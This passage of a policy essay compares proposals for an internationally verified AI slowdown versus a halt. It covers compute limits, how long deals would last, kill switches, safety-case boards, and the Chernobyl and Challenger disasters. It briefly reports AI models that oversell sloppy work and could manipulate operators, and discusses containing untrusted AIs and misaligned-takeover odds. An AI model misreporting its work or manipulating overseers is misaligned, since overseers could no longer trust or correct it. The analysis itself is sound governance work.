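Plan A has the same problem, because regulators must decide which new methods to permit. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after their release. The company's research is public, so everyone learns of the breakthrough at once. Although the monitoring has worked perfectly, regulators disagree about what the evidence means. Chinese regulators think the breakthrough is fine, American regulators think it is frightening, and the two presidents end up shouting at each other before they agree on a ban.

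According to an essay on the website Algorism, drafted with the help of several AI systems, Plan A is unusually rigorous about whatever can be counted, but a person must still decide whether a gap in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. So even the firmer rows of the table involve some judgement. A safety case involves much more, because two hostile governments that disagree about it have no equivalent of recounting a warehouse of chips together until they agree.

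In a later exchange with one of Plan A's authors, the critical essay's author contrasted AI with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can see it. With AI, the warning might be a panel of experts concluding, after much argument, that a project had become dangerous. A treaty with a numerical limit has less of this problem because an oversized training run is a definite event, though inspectors might miss it or notice it too late. Forethought points out that by the 2030s of Plan A's scenario, the world would have so many chips that an intelligence explosion might take weeks or even a single day, so inspectors who needed several days to notice a violation could be too slow.

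Another weakness of the training limit is that it assumes danger comes from new models. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before anyone had trained a system that could substantially automate AI research. After that point, they write, governments would also need to control how people run existing models, which would require more invasive monitoring. METR found that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, which suggests that this point is close or has passed. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need to add rules about running models to those in the 2025 draft.

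### Better algorithms and limits on research

A limit on computation also becomes weaker with time, even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. A government could lower the limits at the same rate, but that would soon affect ordinary people. An H100 is about three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. If the limit on unmonitored clusters started at 16 H100s and fell threefold every year, it would fall to the power of a single home computer in about four years.

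The alternative is to slow the research. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, it takes ln(1,000)/ln(g) years for a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today to need only 10²⁴:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until 10²⁷ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 6 |
| Twofold | 10 |
| 1.5-fold | 17 |
| 1.2-fold | 38 |

At the historical rate, a limit set a thousand times below today's danger level would have no margin left in about six years. A halt meant to last decades would require research to slow to roughly the rate in the bottom row. A joint project that expected to finish in ten years could manage with a smaller slowdown, provided its own discoveries did not leak.

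The historical average may also be a poor guide. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could speed up progress. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Another such jump might give governments almost no warning that their limits were failing, whereas a steady decline in the computation needed would give them plenty. An entirely different way of building AI might need so few chips that counting them would be useless.

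However, one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, many of the gains would be of little use to someone with a small hidden cluster, and researchers without large clusters would make fewer new discoveries.

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict the research directly. It would cover work on more efficient AI chips, on training across scattered computers, and on methods that would greatly increase general ability or reduce the computation it requires. It would exempt narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research, but they think limiting only chips would let AI keep advancing through better algorithms.

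They consider the ban enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. But an idea is much easier to hide than a datacentre. The small number of experts will also help enforcement less as AI takes over more of their work, since a few people with many AI agents could do what once took a large team. To catch them, governments would have to watch what the agents were doing, which again means monitoring how people use models as well as how they train them.

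Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to secrecy. Companies would have to publish their research, and regulators would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. Publication makes it harder for a company to hide a risky project and lets outsiders judge its safety claims. But the banned methods would also accumulate in public, and Forethought warns that a state leaving the deal could adopt all of them at once.

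A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted criminal penalties for spreading new techniques and noted that the United States has restricted publications about military radar since the Second World War. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI. The plan does try to slow algorithmic progress in other ways, mainly by having developers improve their models with more chips instead of better methods.

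Secrecy would not solve the problem even if it worked. Another participant asked what would happen if researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence and only the American and Chinese governments knew about it. Each could secretly run the system on too few chips for inspectors to detect. The deal would then hold only if both governments feared the system too much to build it even in secret.

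## Building slowly under a deal, or halting first

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that limits on chips and research would delay superintelligence, perhaps long enough to solve alignment first. The ban they want would also delay it, so the dispute is about whether AI should keep getting more capable in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project favors building advanced AI slowly under an international deal. Under its Plan A, AIs as good as the best human experts would help solve alignment before anyone built a superintelligence. Under the main alternative, Plan S (for "shut it all down"), governments would stop AI from becoming more capable for at least a few years and decide later how to resume.

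### Plan A by date

Plan A takes the form of a story running from 2027 to 2040. In *AI 2040*, the announcement, the authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. The American government in the story makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it pays. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives the schedule:

| Year | What happens in the story |
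|---|---|
| 2027–28 | The race continues. Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their chips, and all new training stops while they install monitoring equipment. Most other countries join by the end of the year. |
| 2030 | Training resumes under common limits, with nearly all research public. |
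| 2035 | AIs match or surpass top human experts in every field, and the parties stop raising capabilities. |
| 2035–40 | People and AIs work on alignment, which has become a mature science by 2038. |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, people hand more institutions over to AIs, and a careful climb to superintelligence begins. |

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in about 2030. China accepts partly because it fears the same upheavals that the United States fears, and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

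From 2030 the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. Today's companies keep building AI and selling it worldwide. In these middle years, people contain and monitor AIs so that they can get useful work from them without knowing whether they are aligned. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that this would not work on a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling stops at the level of top experts.

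Early on, the AIs help produce AIs that people can trust to do honest alignment research. Far larger numbers of them then work on making superintelligence safe. If even these AIs cannot do that, the parties could keep the ceiling where it is for as long as the deal lasts.

In the story, people hand over the final say on things like nuclear weapons to AIs in 2040, once they are very confident that the AIs are aligned. This is meant to prevent any human from starting a war or wrecking the deal. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Building superintelligence requires still more confidence. It happens soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander says this is for narrative flow, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long to be sure.

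Plan A therefore accepts that alignment must be solved before superintelligence is built and before AIs get real power, and disputes only whether it must be solved before AIs are as capable as top human experts.

Alexander gives several reasons not to take much longer. The deal might collapse, as arms treaties have. Someone with hidden chips might eventually catch up. Better technology might one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't watch every laboratory. Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Given these risks, he thinks a delay of a decade or two, perhaps somewhat more, would be acceptable, but not fifty years.

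Even on the plan's slow path, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and the government starts paying every adult a share of the proceeds. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, seriously doubts that such growth is realistic. The plan could survive much lower growth, but smaller payments would probably make the deal less stable, because the payments are one reason voters might tolerate it.

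### Plan S and MIRI's halt

In the scenario's version of Plan S, a new president seeks a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. Governments ban research into better algorithms, but people keep using the AIs they already have. Even more AI is available than before, because companies can run models on the chips they once used for training. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows to a tenth of its previous speed or less.

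Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, prefers a version that would halt progress for at least three to five years, then build up to top-expert AI and eventually superintelligence, more slowly than Plan A. MIRI's halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long wait and shorten it if they can. One critic of their draft agrees that the world might need to halt for decades but doesn't accept that it will need to. The distinction matters because a government that expects a short halt would spend more on quick alignment work.

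The authors of Plan A are more sympathetic to Plan S than their title suggests. They write that it might be better than their own plan, and Lifland thinks it would be a big improvement on anything that does not involve a deal with China. They also compare Plan A with those other options. Hamamoto collects the estimates, which assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029:

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
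|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal to slow down | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

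The times and the chances of avoiding takeover are Lifland's estimates, and he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. His colleagues disagree widely about the racing plans. Ryan Greenblatt, another author and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, puts the risk of a misaligned takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. Kokotajlo puts it at about 70% and 90%. The Plan D figures rest on somewhat looser assumptions. A modest slowdown by one company therefore cuts the risk by more than half on Greenblatt's estimates, but by less than a quarter on Kokotajlo's.

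The authors disagree much less about Plan A, with risk estimates from 19% to 30%. People who differ widely on how dangerous a race would be can apparently agree that a long, careful slowdown would be much safer. But even the lowest estimate is nearly a one-in-five chance of losing control.

The table has no row for Plan S because the authors gave no comparable figures for it. So the figures are evidence for having some kind of deal, but not for choosing between building and halting under it.

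By August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to Lawfare's interview with him. He was encouraged partly by the petition in which more than a thousand AI company employees asked for the means to slow down.

### Can contained AIs do the hard part?

Plan A depends on there being a level of capability at which AIs can advance alignment research and people can still contain them. Its critics doubt that such a level exists. They expect that an AI able to solve the hardest parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to use or too untrustworthy to rely on.

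Nate Soares has a slightly different worry, which Zvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Soares thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He believes nobody should proceed to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who had spent years preparing to do so would be unlikely to accept this. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He thinks leaders might switch to Plan S in time if the work produced alarming evidence and humanity was unusually competent and lucky.

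Some alignment work is easy to check. If an AI claims that a new training method stops models from tampering with tests, people can rerun the experiment. It is much harder to check an argument that a method will still work on a system smarter than any that exists. Redwood Research found in April that today's models do sloppy work and oversell it, particularly when the results are hard to check, which is a problem for Plan A. AIs have been far more successful in mathematics, where a computer can confirm a proof. In Alexander's best case, the AIs would make alignment more like mathematics by replacing today's designs with ones that people could prove things about. Nobody knows whether such designs are possible.

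One defender of Plan A called it plausible that contained AIs could do the most important work, and said that if they couldn't, the parties could fall back on making humans more intelligent. A supporter of a halt replied that the AIs of the next few years would already give researchers plenty of help, without anyone building smarter ones. This is a good point, because Plan S would leave existing AIs in use. So better AIs would have to improve on today's at alignment research by enough to justify the danger of making them.

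In practice, the containment also has to work at dozens of companies over many years. A single success by a laboratory's best people does not show that the least careful company in the deal will succeed every time.

### How long a deal would last

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that any deal would last. He estimates, with wide uncertainty, a roughly 35–40% chance that within five years a deal would either dissolve or formally survive but stop working properly. He considers the two outcomes about equally likely.

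If 60–65% of deals survive five years, a constant yearly risk of failure would be 8–10%. The share surviving *t* years would be the five-year share raised to the power *t*/5, which gives 36–42% after ten years and about 5–8% after thirty.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is probably too pessimistic. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that *AI 2040* puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48%, so about 52% of deals would survive that long. For both estimates to hold, the yearly risk must drop to about 3–4% after the fifth year. The last column below assumes it then stays at that level.

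| Years after signing | What is due by then | Deals surviving, constant risk | Deals surviving, lower risk after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Earliest end of Lifland's halt | 74–77% | 74–77% |
| 5 | Top-expert AI under Plan A | 60–65% | 60–65% |
| 10 | Superintelligence under Plan A | 36–42% | 52% |
| 15 | Superintelligence under a five-year halt and a ten-year build-up | 22–27% | 42–45% |
| 30 | End of a three-decade halt | 5–8% | 21–29% |

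Even Plan A looks fragile on these numbers. The deal would more likely than not last until top-expert AI arrived, but if the risk of collapse stayed constant, it would probably fail before the alignment work was done. It could collapse when many companies had very capable AIs and nobody yet knew how to align their successors.

A halt planned to last three decades would usually end early, but it could still do a lot of good. At the constant risk, it would last nine to eleven years on average, about as long as Plan A's whole schedule. Lifland objects that those years would be less productive. If a deal dissolved after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had three years of help from improving AIs, while researchers under Plan S would have had much less help. This objection fails if the extra help is mostly worthless or too dangerous to use.

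The calculation also treats the risk as the same for every plan, which it probably isn't. Lifland guesses that deals would fail more often under Plan S, because better AIs could help people develop technologies that stabilise a deal. He isn't confident, since progress could also destabilise it. One critic expects the opposite, because "no new training" is an obvious line for everyone to hold, and once the parties have crossed it, any other stopping point is open to argument. War games offer a little evidence that deals are fragile in general. A defender of Plan A who helped run several said that the agreements in them often broke down, though players have less to lose than real governments.

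The parties might also rebuild a deal after it failed, and even a weakened deal can slow AI development. How bad a collapse would be depends heavily on what has been built by then, as Forethought's objection below discusses.

### What a halt would wait for

Critics also often complain that MIRI's halt has no exit, which its supporters find puzzling. MIRI thinks humanity should build superintelligence eventually, and its draft sets up a body that could change the limits once researchers produced convincing safety cases. Supporters see little point in writing detailed exit rules now for people who will know much more later.

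A defender of Plan A answered that once such a body started approving new AIs, the world would be following something like Plan A anyway. That is largely right, so the two camps seem closer than their slogans suggest. They still differ over how long to wait and what evidence would justify going on. Plan A's regulators could approve a stronger AI because its containment was good enough, while MIRI would want much better reasons to think that the AI itself was safe.

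Ending the halt still depends on people learning something during it. Yudkowsky and Soares put much of their hope in making people more intelligent. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, giving them more years may not solve it, but smarter people might. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The reader compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

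One of Plan A's authors was not persuaded, estimating that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points, would take at least 40 years and probably more than 60, even if AI development stopped for a century. The author added that smarter people might not be more cautious, since many of those racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

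Alignment research might need only a few hundred exceptional researchers, though, rather than a smarter world. The quickest way to get them would be to enhance adults' intelligence, but someone who co-wrote an essay proposing to do this by gene editing now calls it "very overly optimistic" and thinks it would take big breakthroughs. They also think that genetic changes made before birth are quite likely to work within a couple of decades. Those children would then need another twenty years or so to grow up and learn the field, so their first results could be about 40 years away. At Lifland's rate, 2–3% of deals would last that long. Even with the lower risk in later years, 14–22% would.

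So it is reasonable to fund human enhancement during a halt, but unwise to rely on it. A halt could also give people time to improve public debate, develop better ways of monitoring AI, and get used to the idea that a developer must show that a new AI is safe before training it.

### Which is easier to run

Plan S is simpler at the start because regulators would have one main rule, that nobody trains a more capable AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour. Under Plan A, they would have to keep deciding which new methods were safe while companies in many countries pressed them to hurry. Lifland accepts that this makes Plan A easier to get wrong, and that regulators are more likely to cause a catastrophe by letting development go too fast.

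One reader imagined how it might happen. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training data method that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves the method. Academics start to suspect that it has also made the AI smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that a floating datacentre would harm fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. Months later a test suggests that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to ask other leaders to give it up while also dealing with a war and other demands.

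The reader doubted that regulators working this way could slow progress by more than half, and had more faith in their ability to control chips and factories, which are physical objects. The story is invented, but it believably shows how a regulator might fail without anyone being reckless or corrupt.

Under Plan S, governments would still face many of the same decisions when they restarted development, but later, and perhaps with better science and at a slower pace. The plan's simplicity is most valuable if governments are bad at judging safety cases now but likely to improve. One critic thinks Plan A makes sense only if AI governance turns out surprisingly well.

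It isn't obvious which plan would be easier to agree on. Companies and investors would have to give up more under a halt. But Plan A would automate much of the economy within a few years, so voters who already dislike AI might prefer the halt.

### The dry tinder objection

Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets countries keep building datacentres. Forethought compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. Chips would pile up during the slowdown, along with new methods that researchers had published but regulators had banned. If the deal failed, the race would restart with those chips and methods available.

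Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using an estimate from the Plan A team, it assumes that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed that it would be about three times as fast. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would then take:

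| When the deal fails | Compute compared with the start | At five times as fast per tenfold | At three times as fast per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 2 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | 4–5 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe because, as one reader pointed out, an experiment that takes a week still takes a week however many chips are available. But even six weeks would give governments very little time to notice and respond. A country that feared a rival might do this would also be tempted to do it first.

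Plan A anticipates this problem and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's new datacentres if the deal broke down. The datacentres would have kill switches that both governments could use. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its datacentres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would presumably wreck the chips rather than lose them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could go ahead without this arrangement, at greater risk. If the deal collapses, he wants the world to return to roughly the compute it had when the deal began, with less chance of war than if the two sides fired missiles at each other's datacentres.

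Forethought doubts that either side could detect cheating and destroy the chips quickly enough, but its biggest worry is that they would choose not to destroy them. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American datacentres, China could expect to lose its own in return. The chips each country had kept from before the deal would survive, and most of those are American, so China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to about a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. If a president hesitated for a few days, it might be too late to act.

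As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AIs destroy the datacentres automatically when they detect a violation. But this would mean trusting AIs with a decision that could ruin the world economy, when the purpose of the deal is to buy time to learn whether AIs can be trusted. Under the most modest reading of "alignment must come first", this remedy would have to wait until alignment was solved.

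It also suggests reversing the plan by stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly. That would leave much less computing power to fuel a sudden acceleration. But large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller, cleverer ones that don't, and better software is more likely to leak. Forethought leans towards starting this way because it would be easier to add datacentres later than to persuade anyone to demolish them. A participant in the discussion of Plan A thought heavy chip restrictions alone might gain 15–30 years.

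A more drastic version of Plan S would destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them. If that deal failed, countries might need 10–20 years to rebuild before they could train leading AIs again, so how likely the deal was to last would matter much less. One of Plan A's authors called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried most that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful if most other chips had been destroyed. The proposal's supporter replied that hidden chips wear out, perhaps in about five years, and that spies would probably find such a project.

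How much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous a race would have been without the deal. If the race was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up changes little. If the risk was 10%, partly because a shortage of chips would have slowed progress, the extra chips could make a failed Plan A worse than no deal. Forethought still supports the basic idea of slowing down.

### How much time is left

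In Plan A's story, governments have until 2029 to make a deal, but evidence from late 2026 suggests that this may be too late. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also published in November. Its forecasters all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast and METR's finding are probably not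 independent.

Their forecasting record is decent but not perfect. Hamamoto reports that, by their own grading, AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, or about 75% when provisional data up to July 2026 is included. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research moved from 2027 to as late as 2030, then back to about 2028 by August.

Still, if the new forecast is even roughly right, AIs could reach Plan A's 2035 ceiling before its 2029 deal was signed. There would then be no gradual increase in capability to manage. The parties would have to start at the ceiling, or below it if they were willing to give up AIs they already had. Under either plan, their first step would be to stop training more capable AIs.

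The AI Futures Project has already started looking for something quicker than a treaty. In August it suggested that the United States might start by limiting its own companies and then try to extend the limits abroad. One option was a temporary pause on improving leading models, including those that companies use only internally. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

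## Who decides that a system is safe

Whatever method governments use to slow AI down, somebody will eventually have to decide whether the next system is safe enough to build. In a joint project, its leaders might decide. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to get it wrong, even if their mandate told them to stop when the research looked dangerous.

In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the kind of official they fear. This person might see approving research as part of the job, or might not want to look obstructive to keen scientists who guarantee that their next machine will be safe. The scientists would also promise a cure for cancer and enormous wealth if the project would only relax a little. The official would have to refuse thousands of proposals, without exception, probably for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they know less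 about institutions than about machine intelligence, and are less sure of this prediction than of their technical ones.

Even firm, competent officials could eventually approve a dangerous proposal. Suppose a board rejects 99% of the dangerous proposals it sees. After 100 such proposals, the chance that it has approved at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is only an illustration, since a real board's mistakes wouldn't be independent and not every dangerous proposal would end in catastrophe. But a body that judges case by case needs a very low error rate, because even a small chance of error on each proposal adds up over many.

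### Chernobyl and Challenger

Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction with two disasters from 1986, from which they conclude that "three delays seems to be the human limit." They write that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test because they had already aborted it three times, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger because it had already delayed the launch three times.

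The history of Chernobyl is rather different. The best-known official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The plant's staff wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could generate enough electricity to keep the cooling pumps running. They tested this in 1982 and found that the current fell short, then tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. So they had already run the experiment three times before the 1986 test, rather than repeatedly cancelling it.

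On the afternoon of 25 April 1986, the plant delayed the test only because the controller of the Kiev power grid asked it to. The operators resumed lowering the power about nine hours later, then lost control of it, and it fell almost to zero. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but they could raise the power to only 200, so they changed the plan on the spot and carried on.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the operators expected to lose their jobs if they failed to run the test. The IAEA report's conclusions list pressure for production among the causes, but not fear of dismissal or embarrassment over earlier attempts, and they put much of the blame on the reactor itself. Inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly increase the reaction. Engineers had discovered this at another plant in 1983, and the chief designer had promised changes but never made them. Soviet rules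 also didn't require the plant's managers to get outside approval for the test.

The case therefore supports a broader version of the institutional objection. People who wanted a result improvised when they should have stopped, and nobody independent had the power to stop them. There is little evidence that the number of earlier attempts mattered.

The Challenger disaster is a better example. According to the launch history in NASA's copy of the official inquiry, after the agency had settled on 22 January 1986, it postponed the launch three times, for crew training, work at the launch site and a bad weather forecast. It then cancelled one attempt because of a faulty hatch handle followed by high winds. None of these delays involved the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure on 28 January killed the seven people on board.

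The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals might not work in the cold and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, a senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company withdrew its objection.

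The head of engineering, Robert Lund, later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening its engineers were trying to show that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued hard against launching, remembered the discussion the same way.

The most senior managers responsible for the Challenger launch didn't know that engineers had objected to it. People below them, under pressure to launch, had decided not to pass the objections on. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

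### Testing the three-delay limit

Two cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't establish a limit. They would be informative only if safe operations usually had fewer delays. If half of all risky operations go ahead only after three or more delays, two disasters picked at random would both have had that many a quarter of the time.

The number of Challenger delays also depends on which postponements are counted. Yudkowsky and Soares note that they leave out one because it came a month before the launch. NASA had originally planned the flight for July 1985 and then for November, and including those changes would give a larger number.

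The shuttle flight just before Challenger's is a useful comparison. NASA's *STS-61C* shows that Columbia missed six launch dates between 18 December 1985 and 10 January 1986. After the third miss, the launch team still called off three more attempts, twice for weather and once because a broken sensor had lodged in an engine valve. Columbia finally flew on 12 January and returned safely. AmericaSpace's *Mission 61C* (2014) explains that the team was under considerable pressure because Challenger was due to launch only days later. Artemis I, NASA's uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, also missed several dates before flying successfully.

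So three is not a limit, though Columbia's story is not entirely reassuring. On 6 January, workers accidentally drained about 4,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from its fuel tank, and the countdown stopped with 31 seconds left. The Presidential Commission reported that fatigue and shift work had contributed, at a space centre where many employees were working 72 hours a week or more. Columbia's lateness also caused some of Challenger's delays. Pressure to launch is harder to resist when the evidence of danger is a disputed chart about rubber seals than when it is rain, which everyone can see.

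A better argument for the institutional objection is that NASA made a similar mistake again. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work is discussed in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), argues that decisions by politicians, managers and engineers combined in much the same way to cause both accidents. Information had again failed to pass between layers of the agency. An organisation can repeat a mistake even after a famous public inquiry into it, so the founders of an AI project shouldn't assume that knowing about the danger will protect them.

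Some bodies do refuse for decades. Governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 partly to help the whaling industry develop in an orderly way. In 1982 it agreed to stop commercial whaling, and the ban has survived repeated attempts to lift it. Most members have no whaling industry, so they lose little by refusing, and lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes. Members of an AI project would be refusing medicines and income for their own citizens, which is much harder. The whaling ban also led Japan to leave the commission in 2019 and resume commercial whaling.

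### Making the developer prove it

The obvious remedy for what happened to Lund is to place the burden of proof on the developer and keep it there. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a project run by the US government, and most of the proposal would carry over to an international one. The technical staff would have to present a safety case to a board before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop there, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how.

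NASA had a similar rule requiring contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready, but it was reversed in one evening. Such a rule is most likely to fail when nobody has said beforehand how much evidence is enough, because people under pressure can then treat a lack of proof of danger as proof of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set acceptable levels of risk and a separate team to estimate the risk at each checkpoint. That helps, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that no well-established methods exist for forecasting an AI catastrophe, so even an honest team might produce estimates that reasonable people could argue are too high.

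Full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's are not yet possible either. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a strict standard will therefore probably force the project to pause. This answers Yudkowsky and Soares more candidly than most people who propose joint projects do, but the standard would also put the board in the position Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, rejecting one proposal after another while the science catches up.

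The plan has a separate procedure for emergencies. Any employee who saw signs of extreme danger could halt a training run at once, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Boisjoly had no such power and could only argue. A saboteur could also halt a run, so a pause of more than an hour or so would need senior approval, from increasingly senior people as it grew longer. A designated person would carry out the halt and stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The procedure is better suited to sudden alarms than to slow pressure over several years.

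### Who judges, and how they vote

Safety cases need judges who gain nothing from approving them. NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to judge independently before the Challenger accident. The Presidential Commission found that, at the centre responsible for the shuttle's boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. Nobody invited the safety staff to the teleconference about the booster seals. The Soviet Union had no strong, independent nuclear regulator, and officials approved Chernobyl's type of reactor even though it broke many of the country's own design rules.

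Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of civilian experts with legal power to forbid a training run. It would judge technical safety and leave diplomacy and military strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where a panel of four physicists served the committee that advised on the use of the atomic bomb. The physicists were not full members of the committee and could only make recommendations. But suitable experts for the board are scarce, since a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and the project might hire many of those who had heard of them.

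Separating the regulator from the builder is harder in an international project, because the same governments would probably own the laboratory and appoint the regulator. A minister who had spent billions on the laboratory might choose a regulator who was unlikely to close it. A treaty could reduce this danger by giving the regulator its own budget, fixed terms of office, and members from countries with no share in the project. Those countries would have less to gain from approving a system, just as members of the International Whaling Commission without whalers have less to gain from approving whaling, though they would still want any medicines the system helped develop.

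Voting rules can help too, if they make it harder to proceed than to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority vote to pass a checkpoint or resume training after a pause, whereas MacAskill's rules would let the United States start a larger training run alone.

Requiring a supermajority protects a project from a few reckless or self-interested board members, but not from a mistake that all of them share. Suppose nine members are considering an unsafe system, and each has a 40% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they make their mistakes independently, a simple majority of five will approve the system 27% of the time, and requiring six votes cuts that to 10%. But if all nine rely on the same test, and it has a 40% chance of misleading them, the chance of approval is 40% under either rule.

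### Letting everyone see the research

Plan A would rely less on a small group of judges, because companies would have to publish their research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, calls this central to the plan. Roughly speaking, every AI researcher could see whatever any other researcher could, such as training code or the results of experiments. Outsiders could run the same experiments as the companies' staff. Nobody would have direct access to the models' weights, and customers' data would stay private.

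This would be a big change from how outside evaluators work now. When METR prepared a report on risks at several AI companies, it had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a few METR employees could see and discuss all the evidence. One person compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

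Open research would let outsiders look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. They could also see whether a company was keeping to the spirit of a rule, so regulators wouldn't have to write a clause for every possible way around it. Researchers at rival companies would be particularly good at this, since they have the expertise and a reason to complain.

Companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. According to Planned Obsolescence, the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors with better access, which would make it harder to know whether a system deserves trust.

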